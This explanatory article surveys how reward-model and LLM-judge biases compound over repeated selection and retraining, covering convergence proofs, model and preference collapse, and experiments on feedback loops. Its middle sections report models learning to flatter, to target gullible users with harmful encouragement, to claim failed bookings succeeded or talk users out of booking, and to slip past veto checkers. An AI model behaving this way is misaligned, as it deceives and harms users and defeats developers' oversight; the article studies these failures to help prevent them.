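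The researchers found a similar problem in practice when they retested a published correction for length bias. Across all responses to AlpacaEval requests, the correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual requests, however, the four strongest reward models all favored shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them this new bias was stronger than the original one. Best-of-N compares responses to the same request, so only the bias within requests affects its choices. For one reward model, using the corrected scores to choose answers to school math problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

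Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough to rule out substitution, in which correcting one bias makes others grow. Twelve showed that the trained policy improved but did not check for this. In a related case, WildReward's corrected refusal labels made the judge too favorable to refusals.

### Choosing a judge for data selection

Best-of-N and DPO use the extremes of a judge's scores, so the judge's accuracy on the responses it scores highest matters more than its average accuracy. The responses need to come from the policy currently being trained, and the judge has to distinguish between responses to the same request.

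Developers can make a judge more accurate by changing how they read its score. Melikidze and colleagues averaged the possible scores from 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. The judge scored 74.4% on RewardBench 2 this way, and 69.8% when they took only the most probable score. When the judge reasoned in writing first, it put nearly all its probability on a single score for 88% of requests, and 11% of comparisons ended in a tie. Anthropic's judge had become similarly overconfident when it reasoned before choosing between responses.

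Developers can also test a judge with the intended selection rule before a full training run. Zhang and colleagues had two judges choose among a fixed policy's responses, and the average improvement over a single response rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. Quality had therefore not begun to fall with 40 candidates, although the model that graded the winners used the same rubrics as the judges. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running such tests with at least two starting policies and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

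The final check should come from people or from tasks with known answers, because another model may miss the same errors as the judge. The check need not cover much of the data. In the self-training experiment on competition mathematics, 1% of the problems was enough.

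## Mathematical results on repeated selection and retraining

A small advantage in a judge's scores can grow large when a developer repeats selection and retraining, because each new model writes the responses that the judge chooses from next. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved results about the long-run outcome of this cycle in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their main example is image generation, where Midjourney shows users four images for each request and lets them enlarge one. A public dataset of Midjourney's output contains only the enlarged images. The proof requires only that the selector's scores stay fixed, so it also applies to an AI judge.

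### From one round to many

Each round has three steps:

1. The current model produces K outputs.
2. The selector picks one of them. An output x with score r(x) wins with probability proportional to exp(r(x)).
3. The developer trains the next model on many such picks and on nothing else.

With K = 2, the second step is the Bradley–Terry formula behind reward models. If the next model reproduces the distribution of picks exactly, the new probability of x is its old probability p(x) multiplied by a growth factor H(x):

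H(x) = average of K × exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + sum of exp(r) over the other K − 1 outputs)

The factor K appears because x can occupy any of the K places. H(x) is always less than K, so a choice between two outputs can never more than double an output's share. When K is large, the denominator is close to K times the average of exp(r) over everything the model produces. The two Ks cancel, leaving

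H(x) ≈ exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r)

The denominator is now the same for every output, so after t rounds the probability of x is proportional to p₀(x) × exp(t × r(x)), where p₀ is the starting model.

Standard RLHF has a solution of the same form. It maximizes the average reward minus a constant β times the KL divergence from the starting model, and the optimal policy gives x a probability proportional to p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β). For large K, t rounds of selection are therefore equivalent to one complete RLHF run with β = 1/t. For example, a single run with a weak penalty of β = 0.1 can change a policy as much as ten rounds of selection.

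Suppose that 10% of an assistant's answers flatter the user and that the judge scores these one point above honest answers. The odds of a flattering answer start at 1 to 9. For large K, they grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.72, each round. With K = 2, a flattering answer beats an honest one 73% of the time, and the odds grow more slowly. The last column gives the results when half of each training set comes from the starting model instead of from the judge's picks.

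| Rounds | Flattering answers, K = 2 | Large K | Large K, half reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 23% | 17% |
| 3 | 27% | 69% | 27% |
| 5 | 47% | 94% | 32% |
| 10 | 92% | over 99% | 34% |

Best-of-N selects more strongly than this rule because it always takes the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. If the answers differ only in flattery, best-of-8 raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 57% in one round, even if the judge adds only 0.01 points for flattery.

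### Why the scores keep rising

The average of exp(r) rises faster when the scores vary more. For large K, selection weights each output by exp(r) divided by the current average, so the new average is the average of exp(2r) divided by the old average. This equals the old average plus the variance of exp(r) divided by the old average. Ferbach and colleagues prove a version for any K:

new average ≥ old average + ((K − 1)/K) × variance / exp(highest score)

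In the example with K = 2, if honest answers score 0 and flattering ones score 1, the average of e^score starts at 1.17. The lemma guarantees that this average rises by at least 0.049 in the first round, and it actually rises by 0.071.

The average can't exceed exp(highest score), so its increases must eventually shrink to zero, and so must the variance. Selection stops changing the model only when all its outputs have the same score. If the starting model gives the top-scoring outputs some probability, it converges to producing only those outputs, in their original proportions. For example, if 5% of answers flattered the user's intelligence and 5% flattered the user's taste, and the judge gave both the highest score and all other answers lower scores, each kind would end up as 50% of answers.

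The proof assumes that scores have an upper limit and never change, that the next model has enough data and capacity to match the selected outputs perfectly, and that it trains only on those outputs from its predecessor. Companies break all of these assumptions except perhaps the upper limit. They replace judges between versions, stop training early, and mix in human-written examples and old logs. The formula also treats every output separately, but a neural network generalizes, so training on selected answers to lease questions can change its answers about medicine. The percentages in the table are therefore poor forecasts for a real assistant, though the direction of change is more reliable as long as the judge's bias persists from one version to the next.

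Ferbach and colleagues trained an image model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, then generated 50,000 images per round and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, airplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. When the reward was instead the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, no class was targeted, but the class proportions became increasingly uneven because the classifier's confidence varies between classes. A judge that rewards confidence in written answers could likewise favor topics or styles that nobody intended to reward.

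### What reference data change

Reference data are examples from a fixed source, such as human writing or the starting model, that the developer adds in every round. Selection still raises the share of answers the judge favors, but the reference data pull the model back toward their source each time. In the flattery example with large K, the share of flattering answers settles at 34% when reference data make up half of the training data, and at 86% when they make up a tenth. Even 34% is more than three times the starting share, and reference data can remove a fault only if they don't contain it.

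Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on this drift when the reference share is above 1 − 1/K. With K = 2 and two-thirds reference data, no output can become more than twice as common as it is in the reference data. Flattery therefore could not exceed 20%, and it settles at about 12.5%. In the confidence experiment, training on two-thirds real images kept the ten classes close to equal, while the average reward still rose before leveling off.

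*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that above the same threshold, the process converges to a single stable distribution, and small errors in the scores change it only slightly. The required share rises quickly with the number of candidates, K, from 50% for K = 2 to 87.5% for K = 8 and 98.4% for K = 64. Few developers would use that much. However, the threshold is sufficient but not necessary, and the paper also proves stability for an unlimited number of candidates under other conditions.

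Without reference data, a tiny error in the scores can determine the long-run result. If the judge scores flattering and honest answers equally, the share of flattering answers stays at its initial 10%. If it scores flattering answers 0.01 points higher, their share reaches half after about 220 rounds and eventually approaches 100%. If half the training data is reference data, the same error raises the share only from 10% to about 10.1%.

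Zhao and colleagues also allow the scores to vary from person to person. For large K, the winner is the output with the highest average of exp(score), which favors outputs that a few people love. An output that a fifth of raters score 3 and the rest score 0 has an average score of only 0.6, but it beats an output that everyone scores 1. This result depends on the assumption that scores vary independently for each candidate, as if a different person scored each one. That assumption fails when one user compares all the candidates, as Midjourney's users do.

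### Model collapse and verification

Repeated retraining can also reduce variety without any selection. Model collapse is the decline in quality that can occur when models train on the outputs of earlier models. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, review this literature and cite experiments in which rare kinds of output disappear permanently. They cite other work showing that keeping real data alongside generated data can limit model collapse.

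The assumptions of the selection proof rule out collapse. With K = 1 there is no choice to make, so H(x) is 1 for every output and the model never changes. Real models collapse because their samples are finite and their fit is imperfect. If a model gives an unusual but correct answer 1% of the time, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on a sample that missed it would lose that answer. Unlike a judge, which removes the outputs it scores low, chance removes rare outputs regardless of their quality.

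A judge that checks correctness can counteract the decline in quality. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a simple case in which a model assigns one of two labels to each example, a verifier discards some of them, and a new model trains on the rest. If the verifier keeps a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones, the outcome depends on whether the first model's error rate is below

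p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The new model becomes perfectly accurate below the point where the verifier keeps equal numbers of correct and wrong labels, and learns the opposite of the truth above that point.

The judge in the earlier filtering example kept 80% of good responses and 20% of bad ones, so its p* is 0.8. By this theorem, it could rescue the log that was 60% good but not the one that was 90% bad. But the all-or-nothing result requires unlimited data, a simple linear classifier and a verifier that judges each example independently. In a log of open-ended answers, a consistent error among the responses that pass can persist even if most of them are correct.

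The team's experiments used less restrictive conditions. They trained a small transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that characterize a matrix. It solved 20% of new problems to within 1%. When it produced 50 candidates per problem, at least one was correct for 60% of problems, but the one it ranked highest was correct for only 19%. A new model trained on 10 million unverified answers was worse than the original, while one trained on only the correct answers was nearly twice as accurate as the original. An imperfect verifier also helped. If it accepted all the correct answers, it could also accept about half of the wrong ones before the new model lost its advantage over the original.

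In a second experiment, on news summaries written by Llama-2, a stronger model was not a better verifier. A fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but training on its selections worked about as well as training on randomly chosen summaries. Training on Llama-2's own selections produced a model that outperformed the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 picked summaries that were easy to learn from, and that the additional news articles provided new information. The experiment measured quality crudely, by word overlap with human-written summaries.

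These results are consistent with the selection proof. If a verifier scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0, repeated selection leads to a model that gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the starting model. If the verifier also scores flattering answers higher, the flattering correct answers eventually replace the other correct answers.

### Preference collapse in RLHF

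The same formula explains how RLHF can suppress minority preferences even when the reward model is perfect. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. For two responses A and B with β = 1, RLHF's best policy has

odds of A over B = (odds under the starting model) × (odds in people's preferences)

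Suppose 60% of people prefer A, so the odds in favor of A are 1.5. If the starting model already chooses A 90% of the time, the new odds are 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, and the new policy chooses A 93% of the time. If the starting model chooses A only 10% of the time, the new policy chooses it 14% of the time, although most people prefer it. The penalty for moving away from the starting model carries that model's bias into the new policy.

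A smaller β reduces the starting model's influence but exaggerates the majority's preference. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that chooses A and B equally often, the odds of choosing A over B become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the policy chooses A 98% of the time. Ten rounds of selection with large K would have exactly the same effect on a 60–40 split.

Whether always siding with the majority is a fault depends on the question. It is right when 60% of annotators recognize the correct notice period in a lease, but not when 60% prefer concise answers.

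Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a reward for variety. They prove that this makes the policy's probabilities match the reward model's preferences, assuming training finds the exact optimum. The simplest version made the small OPT-1.3B model write gibberish, because there are far more meaningless strings than sensible ones and the variety reward encourages all of them. A second version applies the variety reward only to responses to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability. Compared with standard RLHF, it reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

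Those experiments compared the probabilities of two complete responses, and the starting model usually assigned one a far higher probability than the other. The researchers suspect this is partly because the responses differed in length, since each additional token lowers a response's probability. Two responses can also express the same opinion in different words. A large difference in probability between two responses is therefore weak evidence that a policy has dropped a minority opinion.

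### Selectors with conflicting aims

So far, every selector has wanted roughly what users want. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add attackers who make a fixed share of the picks, for example because a competitor pays them to. The change in users' average reward then depends on two quantities. One is the variance of the users' scores, which always pushes the reward up. The other is the covariance between the users' scores and the attackers' scores, which pushes it down if the two groups tend to want opposite things. (Both use exp(score), as in the original lemma.)

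Suppose users prefer honest answers by one point, attackers prefer flattering ones by one point, and K is large. Flattery disappears if attackers make fewer than about 27% of the picks. If they make 40%, flattery settles at about 28% of answers, so a trait can persist even when most of the picks go against it.

Adding real data is also not a complete defense. When the covariance is negative, Wei and Zhang can no longer guarantee that users' reward stays at or above its level in the real data, but they do not prove that the reward will fall.

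The attackers can also represent a judge's hidden preferences, or the users in LMSYS-Chat-1M who praised a model for going along with inappropriate requests. The covariance depends on what the current model writes, so it can change sign during training. A judge's preference for detail may help while detailed answers tend to be better, then hurt once the model has learned to pad its answers. The lemmas cover this only if developers recalculate the covariance in every round, which requires knowing the users' true scores.

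### Models that train on each other's outputs

Logs often mix conversations from several models, and developers train on outputs from other companies' models. Zhang and colleagues analyze two models, each trained on real data, its own outputs and the other model's outputs. They prove the pair settles at a single stable point if both use enough real data. The proof assumes each training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere and has a single minimum. The losses of large neural networks do not have this property.

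Training a single model on more data selected by its users moves it closer to what they want. With two models, the effect can reverse, because a change in the first model alters the second, whose outputs then change the first again. The paper's example is a text model and an image model whose training pushes each other's outputs in different directions. In its calculation, the change that users want in the text model becomes a change in the opposite direction after passing through both models.

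However, the numbers in this illustration do not satisfy the theorem's conditions. One of the matrices linking the two models has an eigenvalue of −1.64, so repeated retraining would move the pair away from the stable point. The same reversal can occur in pairs that do converge, so the argument still holds, but the reversal happens less easily than the example implies.

An experiment with two image models also found that more selection can help or hurt. One model's users preferred warm colors and the other's preferred cool ones. Raising the share of selected images in the first model's training data from 50% to 60% improved its results when no more than 30% of its generated data came from the other model. When the other model supplied a larger share, the same increase made the results worse. Much of the additional data then reflected the preferences of the other model's users. A developer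 who trains on another product's logs faces a similar risk if that product's users want something different.

### Preferences that change with the model

Users may also come to like what a model gives them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents users' taste as a point that moves part of the way towards the model's average output after each round. Without reference data, the system can settle on any single output, with users' taste fully adapted to it. Which output it settles on depends on where the model and the users started.

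The theorem guarantees this lock-in only for an output that already dominates. If the possible outputs have no features in common, that output must start with more than 87.5% of the model's output, and users' taste must already be close to it. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 images, lock-in also occurred from much weaker starting positions. When the simulated users started out preferring airplanes, airplanes grew from about 10% of the images to more than 95% in 20 rounds, and when they started out preferring cats, cats took over. But the simulated taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so it had little time to change, and the runs mostly repeat the result for fixed preferences.

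Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the model and its users end up in the same state wherever they started. At the strength of preference used in the experiment, the proof applies only if fewer than one image in ten billion is generated. The experiment used 10% generated images, and the classes still stayed close to equal from both starting points. The proof relies on worst-case estimates, so it gives little indication of how much reference data a developer would need.

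The choice of reference data also matters. The team wanted four of the ten classes to each keep at least 8% of the output. An evenly mixed reference set did not achieve this, even when it made up half of the training data. A set chosen to favor those four classes worked at only a third of the training data, but it cost about 7% more because examples of those classes were expensive. If a judge tends to select against honest corrections or concise answers, a developer could similarly add examples of them.

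### Judges that retrain on the policy's outputs

Many companies also update the judge between rounds by training it on new comparisons of the current policy's outputs. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this can reinforce the mistakes the policy exploits, rather than correct them as expected. In the cycle they call "alignment collapse", the policy produces poor outputs that the judge overrates, and the judge then trains on data dominated by those outputs.

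Their main theorem divides the effect of changing the policy into two parts. The first is the change in the current judge's scores, which standard methods such as PPO optimize. The second is the change in the judge itself, since the policy's outputs become its training data. A policy that took both into account would maximize

current score of an output + effect of training the judge on that output on the policy's future scores

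If the judge overrates an output and the new label is accurate, retraining lowers the scores of similar outputs. The second term is then negative, which discourages the policy from exploiting the mistake. Standard training ignores this term. Gauthier and colleagues add a penalty that approximates it, and report that the penalty prevented collapse in simulations and in training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

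The theorem assumes that the judge's training loss has a single minimum and that the judge gets close to it before the policy changes again. Neural reward models violate the first assumption, and systems that update the policy and judge at the same time violate the second. The correction also depends on accurate labels. If an AI judge with the same blind spot labels the new outputs, retraining can raise the scores of bad outputs, and the second term would then reward the policy for producing them. In small-scale tests, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people valued, a problem that more labels alone would not solve.

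## Experiments that repeat feedback and retraining over many rounds

The convergence theorem shows that a fixed preference in a judge's scores spreads through a model round by round if each new model reproduces the selected data exactly. Real language models reproduce their training data imperfectly, so several teams have tested the cycle experimentally. In one experiment, harmful behavior became established within a few rounds, but in another, most planted traits stayed at the same level or declined.

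### Training on the approval of simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what could happen if a developer kept retraining a chatbot on its users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The researchers simulated the users because testing on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for four settings.

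| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user with a problem such as gambling or drinking wants approval to carry on | Encourage the user |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error message | Claim success, ignore the error or discourage the booking |
| Action advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
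| Political questions | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

An LLM played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The LLM was GPT-4o-mini in the action advice setting and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the others. The ratings stood in for human feedback, but because they came from a model with fixed instructions, the experiment also shows what repeated selection by a biased LLM judge can do.

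Each round had four steps:

1. The current model holds 160 conversations, each from a different opening situation.
2. The simulated users rate the replies, and each conversation gets its average rating as a score.
3. The top sixteenth (ten conversations) become good examples, and the bottom sixteenth become bad ones.
4. The model trains on these examples with KTO, and the updated model holds the next conversations.

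The policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It had been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases. The exceptions were some cases in action advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Harm aimed at 2% of users

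In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would rather hear an uncomfortable truth than encouragement they know is bad for them. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behavior, and the others did not. The model received background notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

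Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving appropriate advice to everyone else. The selection rule helps explain how so few users could have this effect. The loop keeps only the top 6.25% of conversations as good examples, so if conversations with gameable users all get top ratings, that 2% of users can supply almost a third of the good examples.

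The model learned to distinguish gullible users from others without being told which were which. In one variation, with equal numbers of gullible and other users, the two groups differed only in their favorite color, and the model learned to encourage people who liked red but not people who liked blue. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with others.

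Public benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. Scores often barely moved even when every user in training was gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the therapy-talk model's scores were no different from the original model's. A developer would have to examine conversations like those used in training and check groups of users separately, because an average over ordinary requests hides harm to a small minority.

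### Vetoes before training

An outside reader can often see that a highly rated reply is harmful. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before each round of training and veto the harmful ones. They tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behavior
- a list of principles, similar to the one in Constitutional AI
- a harm rating from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
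- the general instruction again, but with vetoed conversations added to the bad examples instead of discarded

The vetoes often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was best in every setting. The team also found that the advantages of the 5-point rating and of training against vetoed conversations were not additive.

In therapy conversations and political questions, GPT-4o-mini removed much of the harmful material, and the conversations it accepted were far milder than the usual output of the model being trained. That model still learned to give harmful replies, so training on borderline cases was evidently enough. If users reward a trait, the highest-rated conversations that pass the check tend to be those closest to what the check forbids, and each round moves the model further in that direction.

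In booking assistance, the vetoes stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned the subtler tactic of steering users away from booking at all. GPT-4o-mini often accepted this, even though the researchers had shown it the error messages, told it that users could not see them, and given hiding an error as an example of deception. The new behavior could also be harder to discover after release, because users will eventually find out that a confirmed booking doesn't exist but may never suspect that they were talked out of making one.

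GPT-4o-mini also missed many harmful conversations in action advice, where the model influenced users mainly by leaving things out. A veto limits which behaviors can earn a reward but doesn't change what users reward, so training favors whatever users reward that the checker misses. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar shift when penalizing length made a model more overconfident.

The team also added examples of safe and unsafe answers from two public datasets to every round. This had little effect on harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. In therapy talk, the added examples improved the model's benchmark scores without making the model much safer, which could give a developer false confidence.

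### How realistic the feedback was

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the simulation were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users in the action-advice environment had a good experience whenever they made the harmful choice. The study therefore shows that repeated training on approval can produce these behaviors, but not how often this would happen in a real product.

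*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a milder case with real users, whose "love" reactions to messages were part of the reward. Messages that received this reaction often contained a friendly sign-off such as "bye, sending love!" The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when the reaction had a moderate weight in training, and to 2.8% with a high weight. Only the high-weight model began to say "bye" repeatedly. The flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update was more serious.

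### Larger models and a different algorithm

The 2024 experiments covered only a few models. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings, omitting booking assistance, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gameable. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted how satisfied each user would be, and a separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, measured harm. On 150 responses that the three researchers also rated, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other.

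The effect of model size depended on the setting. In therapy talk, larger models tended to learn behavior that was less harmful to gameable users. The rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model was less harmful. In action advice and political questions, larger models tended to learn more harmful behavior, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72 respectively.

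To find out why, the researchers gradually made action advice more like therapy talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and greater harm. The correlation between size and harm came close to the one in therapy talk only after they also described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to clear warnings, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle cues, such as a message that seeks approval.

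In therapy conversations, safety training rather than size protected the larger models. Two models with 7 billion parameters and no instruction or safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. Replies that asked the user a question also tended to get higher ratings, which was a harmless way to score well.

The training algorithm may be another reason why some models resisted. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO with groups of five responses. If a model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, about 95% of these groups contain no harmful reply, so training on them cannot reinforce one. The loop in the 2024 study ranked 160 conversations together. At the same 1% rate, at least one of them would be harmful about 80% of the time, and a high rating would put it among the ten good examples. Selecting extremes from a large log can bring rare behavior into training. Eshuijs and colleagues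 did not train the same models with both methods, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

### Traits copied without a judge

The main evidence against automatic amplification comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They planted one of seven traits in a model, then trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs. The traits were a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, a habit of giving harmful advice, and pessimism about the stock of the chipmaker NVIDIA.

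In the supervised version, the researchers fine-tuned an initial model on a few examples of the trait. The resulting "seed" model then answered ordinary questions about work, health and everyday decisions. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers, had it answer more questions, and repeated the process. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100, on 12 test questions. The team counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

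Most traits persisted or faded. With larger training sets, the bliss trait lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. Some traits grew in runs with very little data, but this growth was fragile. The lucky trait grew when the seed model was trained on 24 examples and each later cycle used 30 or 40. With two more seed examples, it almost vanished by the sixth cycle.

The researchers repeated the amplified runs with different random choices. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 repetitions that kept the original seed model, but in only one of 170 when the seed model was retrained as well. Hopelessness was by far the most repeatable trait, with amplification recurring in about 60% of its repetitions that kept the original seed model.

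When a trait grew, the model's writing usually deteriorated. One model with the "lucky" trait answered almost entirely in emojis, and models with the "hopeless" trait repeated the same apology. In the runs where sycophancy grew, however, the answers remained superficially fluent while praising dangerous decisions, such as stopping medication. Developers therefore could not rely on incoherent output to reveal sycophancy, one of the traits they most need to detect.

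Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-form documents, to imitate how AI-written text enters the training data for future models. Only 12 of 270 trials (4%) showed amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for harmful advice. In the clearest examples, the trait grew when each model trained on 30 documents and stopped growing when it trained on 50. Amplification was somewhat easier to reproduce in this setting than in the supervised one.

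These results are consistent with the convergence theorem, which predicts no change when no judge chooses between outputs. The supervised and document experiments are good evidence that a trait does not usually grow just because models train on each other's outputs. They do not test what happens when a judge prefers outputs with the trait.

### Continual and restarted training

In their third experiment, which used DPO, Roe and colleagues added a preference for the newer model. In each cycle, they treated the latest model's response as preferred and the initial model's as rejected, as if users or a judge always liked the newer model better. No person or model compared the responses, so the experiment tested only the consequences of this assumed preference.

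In the continual version, each cycle started from the previous cycle's weights. The lucky and bliss traits grew strongly across a wide range of settings, in some runs until nearly every answer was an extreme example. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly increased. Most answers remained coherent, though their sentences became shorter. The lucky trait showed the same growth when the rejected responses came from the model two generations back instead of the initial model.

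In the restarted version, each cycle trained the initial model again, using preferred responses from the latest model. The traits mostly stopped growing, except in a run with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, where growth stopped after the second cycle.

DPO's frozen reference copy helps explain the difference. In continual training, that copy is the previous cycle's model, so each cycle limits drift from that model rather than from the original. Suppose 10% of answers show a trait, and each cycle doubles the odds of the trait relative to its starting model. Five continual cycles would raise the odds from 1:9 to 32:9, or 78% of answers. Five restarted cycles would each end at 2:9, or 18%. In practice, the change in each cycle also depends on how much the preferred and rejected responses differ.

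Continuing from the previous weights was not enough by itself to cause significant amplification, since Roe and colleagues found none when they trained a single model continually on its own documents, with no rejected examples. They recommend limiting the number of DPO rounds that build on one another. Their experiments were small, with at most a few hundred pairs per cycle in most DPO runs, and used only Qwen and Llama models, so a developer's much larger training process could behave differently.

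### When dissatisfied users leave

A model can also change its future training data by driving some users away. If an assistant serves one group badly, people in that group may stop using it, and the next log will contain fewer of their requests. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated this process in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. "Performative" means that using a model changes the data its developer later trains it on.

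They did not observe real users leaving. Instead, they reduced the disadvantaged group's share of the requests on a fixed schedule, from 40% to 22% over three generations in the main news experiment. In each generation, the current model responded to new requests, and the next model trained on the responses. Some runs continued from the previous model's weights, and others restarted from the base model. There were three tasks:

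- continuing American news articles, with left-leaning articles as the disadvantaged group
- answering requests for creative writing (the disadvantaged group) or for knowledge
- solving mathematics problems, with hard problems as the disadvantaged group

In the news task, a classifier judged whether each continuation leaned left or right. The test used equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles, so an unbiased model should score about 50%. Llama-3.1-8B gave these results:

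| Training data and starting point | Right-leaning at the start | After three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Human text, continued weights | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Model's text, continued weights | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| Human text, restarted | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Model's text, restarted | 55.9% | 64.9% |

Training on the model's own text increased the bias much more than training on human text with the same changes in group size. Restarting reduced the bias's growth but didn't stop it. Text quality also fell when models trained on their own output, from 2.54 to about 2.3 on a scale where 3 means clean, readable text.

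The evidence that departing users caused the extra bias is weaker. In a test with Llama2-7B, right-leaning continuations rose from 58.0% to 74.0% when the left-leaning group shrank, and to 74.6% when its share stayed the same. They rose only to 70.6% in a loop that reused the same prompts every time, so new prompts seem to have mattered more than the change in group size. The paper is inconsistent about whether left-leaning articles made up 40% or 60% of the original data.

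In the creative writing task, models increasingly preferred the qualities of factual answers to those of creative ones, and here the bias did grow faster in the simulated loop. In mathematics, the accuracy gap between easy and hard problems narrowed, but overall accuracy fell. A developer who tracked only the gap between groups could mistake a general decline for progress on fairness.

### A remedy based on selection

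Keeping the original human data and all later data in the training set worked well for creative writing. For news, it only slowed the growth in bias. Wang and colleagues therefore developed a selection rule that generates at least four responses to each request and scores each one as

score = quality + 3 × match

In the news task, quality is a readability score between 0 and 1, and match is +1 if the response is similar enough to the original human continuation and −1 if it is not. A matching response always ranks above a non-matching one, however readable the non-matching one is. The rule also samples more responses from the disadvantaged group to make up for its shrinking share of requests.

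This rule reduced bias more than any alternative in the news task, including taking the best response to each request. It came second to keeping the old data in the creative writing task. But the rule needs a human-written continuation for comparison, which most chat logs lack. A developer could sometimes use a user's correction instead, although that would cover only a small share of conversations.

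The team also ran a small DPO test on the news task, using readability alone to decide which response was better. The share of right-leaning text fell from 63.1% to 61.3% with continued weights and to 62.5% with restarts. Readability improved from 2.28 to 2.50 with continued weights. Repeated preference training therefore did not increase the political bias when there was no obvious reason for right-leaning text to score higher.

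### Why the results differ

Much of the difference in these experiments' results comes from three design choices: whether each round continues from the previous round's weights, whether training penalizes bad examples, and whether the reward favors the trait.

| Experiment | Weights carry over | Bad examples penalized | Reward favors the trait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, KTO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rapid growth |
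| Williams and colleagues, best examples only | Yes | No | Yes | Similar, but slower and less reliable |
| Roe and colleagues, supervised | Mostly no | No | No reward | Mostly persisted or faded |
| Roe and colleagues, continual documents | Yes | No | No reward | No significant growth |
| Roe and colleagues, continual DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes, by assumption | Growth, strongest for two traits |
| Roe and colleagues, restarted DPO | No | Yes | Yes, by assumption | Mostly no growth |
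| Wang and colleagues, supervised news | Both tested | No | No reward | Growth, slower with restarts |
| Wang and colleagues, DPO on readability | Both tested | Yes | No obvious link | Slight fall |

The choice of what to reward seems to matter most. When weights carried over between rounds and training penalized bad examples, harmful behavior grew rapidly if simulated users approved of it, while political bias fell slightly if the reward was for readability. A developer can't assume that a trait that faded in supervised training is safe from amplification, because the outcome could be different if a judge later begins to prefer it.

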